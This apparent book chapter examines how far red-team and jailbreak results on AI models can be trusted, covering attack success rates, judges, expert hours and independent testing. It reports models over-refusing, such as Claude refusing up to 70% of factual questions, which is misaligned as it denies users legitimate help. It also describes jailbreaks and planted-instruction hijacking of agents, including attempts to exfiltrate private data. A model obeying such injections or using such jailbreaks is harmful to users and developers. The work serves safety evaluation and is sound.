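MLCommons has built a benchmark that borrows from red teaming. For the version released in October 2026, Maple and colleagues chose 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They tested eight models that anyone can download on these prompts, first in their original wording and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

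The results for each kind of harm are more interesting than the average:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Under attack, these models are almost equally safe on violent crime and sexual content, although the scores without attack would lead a buyer to think them far safer on violent crime. The models had learned to refuse plain requests about violence very reliably, so their safety in that category had further to fall when an attacker disguised the request.

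The gap also varied between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or given harmful answers in a form the automated judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

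The judge is a serious weakness. It passed 16.4% of the responses that human labellers had marked unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had marked safe. The second error rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the reported unsafe share would then have been above 37% even if every response had been safe. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than most, but nobody knows by how much. The direction of the overall change is therefore more certain than its size.

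In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average gap for text-only models was larger, at 19.8 points, and MLCommons reported that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. The models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the drop to 7.57 points is not a sign of progress.

The benchmark also doesn't measure the worst case. Its attacks are already known, each is limited to one message, and nobody revises them after seeing the model's reply. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. For eight of the models, the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and the longer conversations did not always succeed more often.

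### From discovery to repeatable test

Once a red team has found a failure, the developer can turn it into a benchmark by keeping the attack and adding variants and a scoring rule. The developer can then run the benchmark on every later model, so the red team's discovery keeps producing evidence after the exercise ends.

OpenAI used red teamers' work to build two tests for ChatGPT Agent. The first used situations in which red teamers had planted instructions for an agent to find. ChatGPT Agent ignored the instructions 95% of the time, compared with 89% and 82% for two versions of its predecessor, Operator. The second used prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. ChatGPT Agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for an earlier model, o4-mini.

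Repeating a test can also show when a newer system does worse than an older one. In a related test, where the attack tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, ChatGPT Agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator. A new red team could easily have missed that decline because it would have tried different attacks.

Testers and developers can repeat the cycle of attack and repair several times before release. Britain's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven, and says it also used universal jailbreaks from the institute to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

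Competitions can supply many such tests. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, taking at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time might therefore start with the attacks that beat the most robust model.

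Adversarial tests become less useful over time because developers fix the failures they reveal and attackers change their methods. OpenAI said its older test of forbidden requests had become too easy to give a useful signal, and that it planned to stop publishing it. A reused test also carries over its makers' ideas about harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use collections of red-team prompts. Ten had reused existing collections, usually along with their definitions of harm. One of them noticed that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same actions reworded.

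### Who tested, for how long and with what access?

A red-team result depends heavily on who does the testing. Three groups looked for biological risks in ChatGPT Agent or early versions of it. Sixteen specialists sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. The AI Security Institute, which had inside information, found seven universal jailbreaks. Any one of these results would be a hard basis for judging how safe the product was. Skill also varies within groups, and a few talented people had an outsized influence on the results of Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

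One remedy is to report the effort along with the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers put that cost at less than $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol when the estimated cost reached $14,000. A report that testers found no jailbreak is much more useful when it includes the estimated cost of the search, though a state or a rich criminal group can spend far more than $14,000.

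Inside access makes test results harder to interpret, because testers who have it find failures that ordinary attackers might never find. The AI Security Institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The seven jailbreaks therefore overstate what an outsider could easily have done. But the access also helped the institute judge an outsider's chances. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

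How much a null result proves also depends on the size of the study. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help novices answer questions about making biological threats. On one quiz, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it; on the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and reported that there wasn't one. That conclusion is fair, but the study was too small to rule out a modest uplift.

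### Harms without an attacker

Some harms occur without anyone attacking the model. People may come to rely on a chatbot too much, or take bad advice from it over several months, and a few hours of adversarial prompting will not reproduce that. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook harms that emerge when models, users and their surroundings interact.

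One of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long use of a mobile phone would harm the user's eyesight. In English, the model answered that it inevitably would and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Neither the question nor the user was hostile, and a tester who worked only in English would have missed the Chinese answer. Most of the practitioners still studied single messages, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

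Red teams can fix part of this. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends testers with varied backgrounds, including members of the public, and tasks that take several turns. Such testing would probably have caught the eyesight answers. To learn what a million people do after a year of such answers, researchers would still have to study actual use.

### Was it "security theater"?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming was "security theater", a show of safety that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. The exercises had no common method and often no clear purpose. Some paid testers had only 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of what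 went wrong. It was often impossible to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, and no exercise led a company to withhold its model.

In all six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their paper is often remembered as a case against red teaming, but they wanted companies to continue it. They objected to treating a vaguely defined exercise as an answer to every worry about safety.

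Some of that complaint is now out of date. The ChatGPT Agent system card reports the threat model for its biological tests, the number of testers and submissions, the hours one outside group spent, and several rounds of repair and retesting. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the improvement is uneven, even within one document. The ChatGPT Agent system card also says that several security organisations tested whether planted instructions could hijack the agent, but it doesn't name them or say how many of their attacks worked.

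## Can red-team results be turned into comparable numbers?

In the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives an attack success rate of 8.5%, for a much newer model facing 1,810 hijacking attacks that Gray Swan collected. The first figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that at least one of 15 does. If only about 0.6% of single attempts against a model succeeded, its success rate over 15 attempts could still be 8.5%.

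### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two such rates can be compared. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, much as a poll estimates how a country will vote. Three choices fix that quantity:

- the goal distribution, meaning which harmful things attackers ask for and how often
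- the success criteria, meaning which replies count as harmful
- the conditions, such as the attacker's method, knowledge and resources.

The broadband company's red team tried to get other people's addresses, had to decide whether a street name without a house number counted as a success, and worked for one afternoon with the filter off. If the company changes the target, the definition of success, or the test conditions, it is estimating something else, even though it will still call the result an attack success rate.

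The term "attack success rate" causes confusion because many studies count the goals achieved, not the attacks that worked. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful questions and tries each one 50 times. If 60 of the questions get a harmful answer at least once, many researchers would report a success rate of 60%, even if only 60 of the 5,000 attempts worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors have some reason to prefer the new treatment. If the 65% were alive after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would be worthless, however many patients took part. It would lack conceptual coherence, because the two rates would estimate quantities that don't make sense to compare. The rates also need measurement validity, meaning that each one accurately measures what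 it is supposed to. A trial that recorded some dead patients as alive would lack validity even if it followed everyone for three years.

### One try or the best of fifty

A common mistake is to compare attack success rates based on different numbers of tries. If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or 36%. Someone who counts it as successful if any of 50 tries works will therefore report a success rate of 64% for the same attack.

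| Chance of success per try | Best of 10 tries | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real case. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's team sampled 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and used the one a scoring program rated most harmful, but sampled only one response with the older method. The new method may well be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

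Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests. The method varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, so they sampled 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness had made some requests less likely to succeed and given others a small chance where they had almost none. This hardly changed the average, but a small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

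They also tested how far someone could get without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one to a version of Llama 2 50 times, with the randomness of its responses set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as though some sophisticated jailbreaks did no better than repeating the plain request. Llama 2 is an old model and newer ones may not give way so easily, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of at least one success.

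The table converts a one-try rate into a 50-try rate correctly only if every request has the same chance of success. If two requests in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, the rate is 2% after one try and still 2% after 50. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts is compatible with any single-attempt rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that was weaker on a single try was stronger by the fifteenth.

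Each way of counting suits a different kind of attacker. A one-try rate fits an attacker who loses the account after one suspicious message, while a best-of-thousands rate fits a fraud gang with a thousand accounts. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI plots Astra's results against the number of attempts, so readers can choose the point that fits the attacker they are concerned about.

### A faulty judge

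Testers usually make too many attempts to read every reply, so they use a program, called a judge, to score them. Suppose the broadband company attacks two suppliers' chatbots 100 times each. Chatbot A leaks 10 addresses and chatbot B leaks 20. The judge flags any reply containing a street address, so it catches every leak. But when chatbot A refuses, it sometimes suggests writing to head office and gives the address, so the judge also flags 18 of its 90 refusals. Chatbot A's measured leak rate is therefore 28% and chatbot B's is 20%, so the company buys chatbot B, even though it leaks twice as often as chatbot A.

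The general formula is:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In their example, half the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. But it catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second model. The measured attack success rates are therefore 60% and 46%.

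Real rankings have flipped in this way. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with two judges. It succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when judged by ChatGPT. A buyer who saw only one set of results would not know that the other set reversed the ranking.

If people label a sample of each model's replies, the testers can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the formula for the true rate. For chatbot A, this gives the correct rate of (28% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely check their judges separately for each model.

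It is easier to recheck only the attacks that were judged successful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful goals. Three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. This should remove many false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful replies that the first judge missed, so it could only lower the measured success rate.

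### Prompts that distort the score

A rate can also mislead because of what the testers asked. The comparison of 17 jailbreak methods counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. It also included ten prompts about political activities and reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten prompts against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two others clearly would not, and the remaining seven were debatable.

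For the same reason, it is risky to conclude that a model is weaker on one kind of harm than another. The prompts about hate speech may be harder to refuse than those about adult content, and test designers seldom try to match them for difficulty.

Comparisons can also be skewed by prompts that put one model at a disadvantage. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 59%. For high-risk biology, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. But OpenAI discloses that it had used attacker programs to create prompts that would beat its earlier models, which put those models at a disadvantage. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This is a fair check on whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacker it trained against, but it doesn't remove the older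 models' disadvantage. The scores are good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks designed for it.

### Hours of expert work

Some testers report how much work it took to break a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The time needed is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a success rate, because it describes the obstacle an attacker faces. Using it this way assumes the expert's skill is a reasonable guide to the attacker's. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

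The more recent figures are for cyberattacks. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to the technology site The Decoder. The security firm Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

The six-hour figure for hacking can't be compared directly with the 10-minute and seven-hour figures for biology, so a regulator who put all three on one graph would be wrong to conclude that progress had stalled. Times vary greatly by topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

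The 40-fold improvement is also less certain than it sounds. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, so the figure leaves out whatever time its discoverer spent finding it. Search times depend on luck, too. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, a single search that ends after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time anywhere from about two to 277 hours.

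Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute's team got its answer only after a program had sent the model thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, jailbreaking the same model could take many hours of human work with the old methods but very few with the new one.

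Even a well-measured time covers only the first step towards harm. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### Money

Cost is a useful measure because it puts people's time and computing in the same unit. If each try costs one cent and one in 1,000 works, the average cost per success is $10. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead estimates the cost of the whole search for a universal jailbreak.

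FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 for the two most robust models is only a lower limit. Nobody has measured the true cost, which could be $15,000 or $15 million, so a regulator would be wrong to treat $14,000 as the price.

Only the first attacker has to pay the $14,000 to search for a jailbreak. If that person posts it online and 1,000 people use it before the developer reacts, the search has cost $14 per user.

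Spending on defence is also hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip). The figure excludes the computing that the attacker programs used. OpenAI adds that better attackers now get more out of the same computing, so 200,000 hours next year may be a much harder test.

### From a small test to millions of uses

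Nobody can run a billion tests before a release, so some researchers extrapolate. Feng and colleagues try each harmful request 100 times and estimate how the chances of success vary between requests. They then predict the share of requests that will have succeeded at least once after a larger number of tries, N, from the share after n tries:

success by N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success by n tries) × (n/N)^α

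The exponent α depends on how the chance of success on a single try varies across requests. If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 90% should have succeeded after 1,000.

The test covered 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. On average, the formula's predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that will never succeed. The formula's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases, once by six points, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast. The exponent also applies only to one set of requests, one attack and one judge, so a regulator can't use it for another test.

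Jones and colleagues forecast failures across many different prompts. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one prompt's chance of producing the harmful reply. A million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one failure. The researchers extrapolate from the ten highest values of p in their test, assuming that these, once rescaled, follow a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Their forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the time.

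The longest extension they checked was a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold extension, and their experiments can't confirm that the line stays straight that far. They also left out attackers who adapt. A developer might correctly forecast one failure in ten million uses, but the forecast could become wrong within days if someone posts a jailbreak that works every time.

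### What a reported number must include

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. A reader usually can't repair this afterwards without very detailed logs. For a number to mean anything, a report has to state at least the following:

- **Model version.** OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.
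- **Safeguards on or off.** Astra's jailbreak scores are for the model without its production safeguards. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, and the institute could not verify the final configuration. The six hours therefore apply to the earlier safeguards.
- **Attempts allowed**, and whether one success among them is enough.
- **The judge**, with its error rates on each model.
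- **The threat model**, including what the testers were after, what they knew and how long they had.
- **Uncertainty.** OpenAI gives a 95% range of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's 91.5%. A range like this covers luck in the sample, but not a biased judge or a better attacker.

The broadband company has been using a leak rate of 5% with the filter on. That figure comes from 40 conversations by five testers in one afternoon, two of which leaked an address. The 95% range is 0.6% to 17%, even if the conversations were independent. The company would also have to state that the testers developed their attacks with the filter off, then turned it on and replayed the six that had worked. None of them tried to get past the filter, which is what the jealous former partner would do as soon as it blocked a reply.

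## Why might outside testing deserve more belief than a developer's own?

The broadband company could publish every detail of its red team's afternoon, and readers might still wonder whether it would have disclosed a worse result, because it earns money from the chatbot only after launch. An outside tester with no stake in the launch seems more credible. Outsiders may also know methods that the company lacks, a second team can show whether a result repeats, and a public body answers to somebody other than shareholders. These reasons are separate, and a given outsider may offer only one of them.

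### Finding a failure and reporting it

The likelihood ratio of 0.5 for the red team's null result after the fix took for granted that the team would report any leak it found. Without that assumption, the formula for a clean report is:

likelihood ratio = 1 − (chance of finding a failure × chance of reporting it)

Both chances apply to a dangerous model, and the formula assumes that an acceptable model always gets a clean report.

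If a chatbot has a 50% chance of being leaky, a clean report from an outside team that finds leaks half the time and always reports them lowers that chance to 33%, because a leaky chatbot is half as likely to get a clean report as one without a leak. An in-house team may be just as good at finding leaks, but if its company publishes only 40% of those it finds, a leaky chatbot would get a clean public report 80% of the time. An identical clean report would then lower the chance only to 44%.

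Extra skill may not make up the difference. If the in-house team found 90% of leaks but the company still reported only 40% of what the team found, the ratio would be 0.64, and a clean report from the weaker outside team would still count for more. The company would have to report at least 56% of what its testers found for its own clean report to count as much.

A company can become less likely to report a problem without anyone lying. It might fix a leak, retest, and describe only the last round, or decide that an odd result came from a faulty test.

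A developer that reports a failure in its own model deserves more belief than usual, because it has little reason to invent one. A firm that sells AI security products has a commercial reason to report failures, so its warnings deserve somewhat less belief, and a report from it that finds no failures would be unusually good evidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit comes from a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

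Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the state had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

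The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
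- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more (up to 52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors, so the researchers could judge the auditors' accuracy in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. When the colleges re-checked, they found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit for 73% of plants, while the colleges found 19% in that band. An auditor who wants to please a client without attracting attention would presumably report a reading just under the limit.

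The table below shows the results for all pollutants together. The last two rows follow from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a plant as over the limit when it was under.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations that auditors reported as passes | 65% | 14% |
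| Passes that hid a violation | 34% | 8% |

The likelihood ratio for a pass, shown in the third row, was 0.65 under the old system, so the regulator learned very little from a pass. It fell to 0.14 under the new system. The reform cut false passes by about 80%.

Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports across the two groups and found far fewer passes when the plant wasn't paying. All of these auditors were outsiders, so being an outsider was not enough to make them honest.

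About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The fall was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was many times the limit, so a plant slightly over had little to fear from an honest report.

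The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this evidence doesn't come from a random comparison. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator rewrote its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors.

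It is less clear how far the result applies to AI, because a second red team, unlike a second visit to the same chimney, can get a different answer even when both teams are honest.

### When the client pays for the rating

Credit-rating agencies are also outsiders, but before 2008 the biggest ones were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded. They grade bonds from AAA downwards by how likely the borrower is to repay. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) reports a US Senate investigation's finding that the agencies later downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities built from subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) in 2006, and 91% of those built in 2007. An analyst at Standard & Poor's had complained in an email of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

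An outside opinion can do more damage than none if people trust it so much that they stop checking for themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, said that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on credit rating agencies. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that two of those agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, later settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings.

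Levin blames not only the fees but also mathematical models that rested on almost no data about the new kinds of mortgage. An honest agency using the same models would have got many ratings wrong. An older episode isolates the effect of the fees better. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, Moody's gave the higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

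*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favorable account of the same period. It finds that once issuers were paying, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those that charged investors. It attributes this to paying clients sharing private information, which would mean that some of the higher ratings simply reflected better information.

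A paying client may both raise the agency's chance of finding a problem and lower its chance of reporting one. Outside evaluators of AI models who rely on the developer for access or money face the same trade-off.

### New methods and repeated tests

Even an honest developer might want outside testers, because they may use different methods. If two teams each miss half of all leaky chatbots, and their misses are independent, only a quarter will get past both. If the teams use the same methods, they may miss the same half, in which case a second clean report adds nothing. The second team therefore needs to use different methods from the first, which having a different employer doesn't guarantee.

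A second team that repeats the same test can find out whether luck, scoring mistakes or software errors affected the first result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the association of leading AI developers, says that repeat tests often reveal mistakes in how the first team ran the test, as well as results that change with small differences in wording. But the second team needs nearly the same version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and it often can't get them.

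Limited access also reduces what new methods can add. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out that outsiders can mostly just send prompts and read the replies, and compare this to "asking a machine whether it is safe". The comparison is too harsh, since a red team that gets a model to leak an address has observed the leak directly and isn't relying on the model's claims about itself. But they are right that an outsider limited to prompts can't inspect a model's internal workings for a flaw that its replies don't show.

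### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. They published the results on the same day in August.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, so their praise for each other is the most believable part of the results. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best of the models it tested at following their developer's instructions when a user pushed against those instructions. OpenAI also disclosed that its scoring program had wrongly marked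 the Claude models down in one jailbreak test, and said that Claude was about level with o3 after allowing for the errors.

The criticism was also useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with clearly harmful requests more readily than it expected. OpenAI found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and that they refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI says Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, so everyone else probably learned more from the exercise than OpenAI did.

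The two companies' tests of each other's models are weak evidence about independent testing in general. The models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the outcome. The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid misunderstandings. Each also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged politeness. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that required access to o3's private reasoning, and they left out the stronger o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, since each knew its own models much better. Neither set out to check the other's published safety scores.

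### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked some published scores, though not safety scores. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with the score from its own run.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
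| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch's is statistically significant. Leaving out Mistral's score, which came from a third party that the company endorsed, six of the seven reported scores were higher than Epoch's. The seven averaged 1.1 points higher, which is well within what chance would produce. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers routinely make up their numbers, because a comparison like this would be a good way to detect it.

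But for any one model, Epoch's comparison would have missed an exaggeration smaller than about four to six points. It also covers only one benchmark, and outsiders can get the questions and run that test themselves. Like the auditors in Gujarat after the reform, developers may report honestly there because somebody might check. Outsiders can't easily repeat a private red-team exercise on an unreleased model. The comparison also leaves out results that developers chose not to publish, so it would not detect a company that reported accurate numbers but only the favorable ones.

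### Who does a public body answer to?

A government tester has no shares in the company and doesn't need its business, which removes one motive for leniency. But a government may still be lenient because it wants its country's AI industry to do well or wants to avoid a fight with it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that US regulators kept rating banks as safe and sound, often until just before they collapsed. It concluded that the regulators had the powers they needed but often lacked the political will to use them, and that the industry had lobbied hard. In Gujarat, the courts brought in private auditors because the state's inspections seemed to have failed.

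Public bodies may have classified knowledge that private testers mostly lack, for instance about weapons, where the Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside help is particularly valuable. They also have a better claim to legitimacy. If a public body decided that five leaked addresses a month was too many, the customers could complain to the politicians responsible for it. They have no such recourse with the broadband company's engineers, who might measure the leaks just as accurately.

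### The case for in-house testing

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it. Its members have an interest in this conclusion, since they would bear much of the cost and inconvenience of compulsory outside testing, but their arguments are still good.

Insiders know the system and start early, when flaws are easier to fix. They also have far more computing power. Most outside groups could not get the 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI estimates for one part of its red teaming of GPT-6 Astra, and FAR.AI had 40 hours to test ChatGPT Agent. Few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, according to the Forum, and giving any outsider deep access creates another possible way for someone to steal the model. Outsiders who find a flaw usually have to report it to the developer anyway, because only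 the developer can retrain the model or change its filters.

All of this makes in-house testers more likely to find a failure, but no more likely to report it. In-house testing is hard to beat for deciding what to fix, because the company's engineers mostly need failures to be found, but the public also needs them to be reported.

A company can gain some of the benefits of outside testing by separating its testers from the teams whose work they test. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single credit-rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage-based securities more accurately than the team that won business by rating them. The US Navy's submarine testers are also insiders, but they answer to someone outside the submarine programme. The Forum allows internal assessors if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams whose work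 they assess, though an outsider will struggle to tell whether they are.

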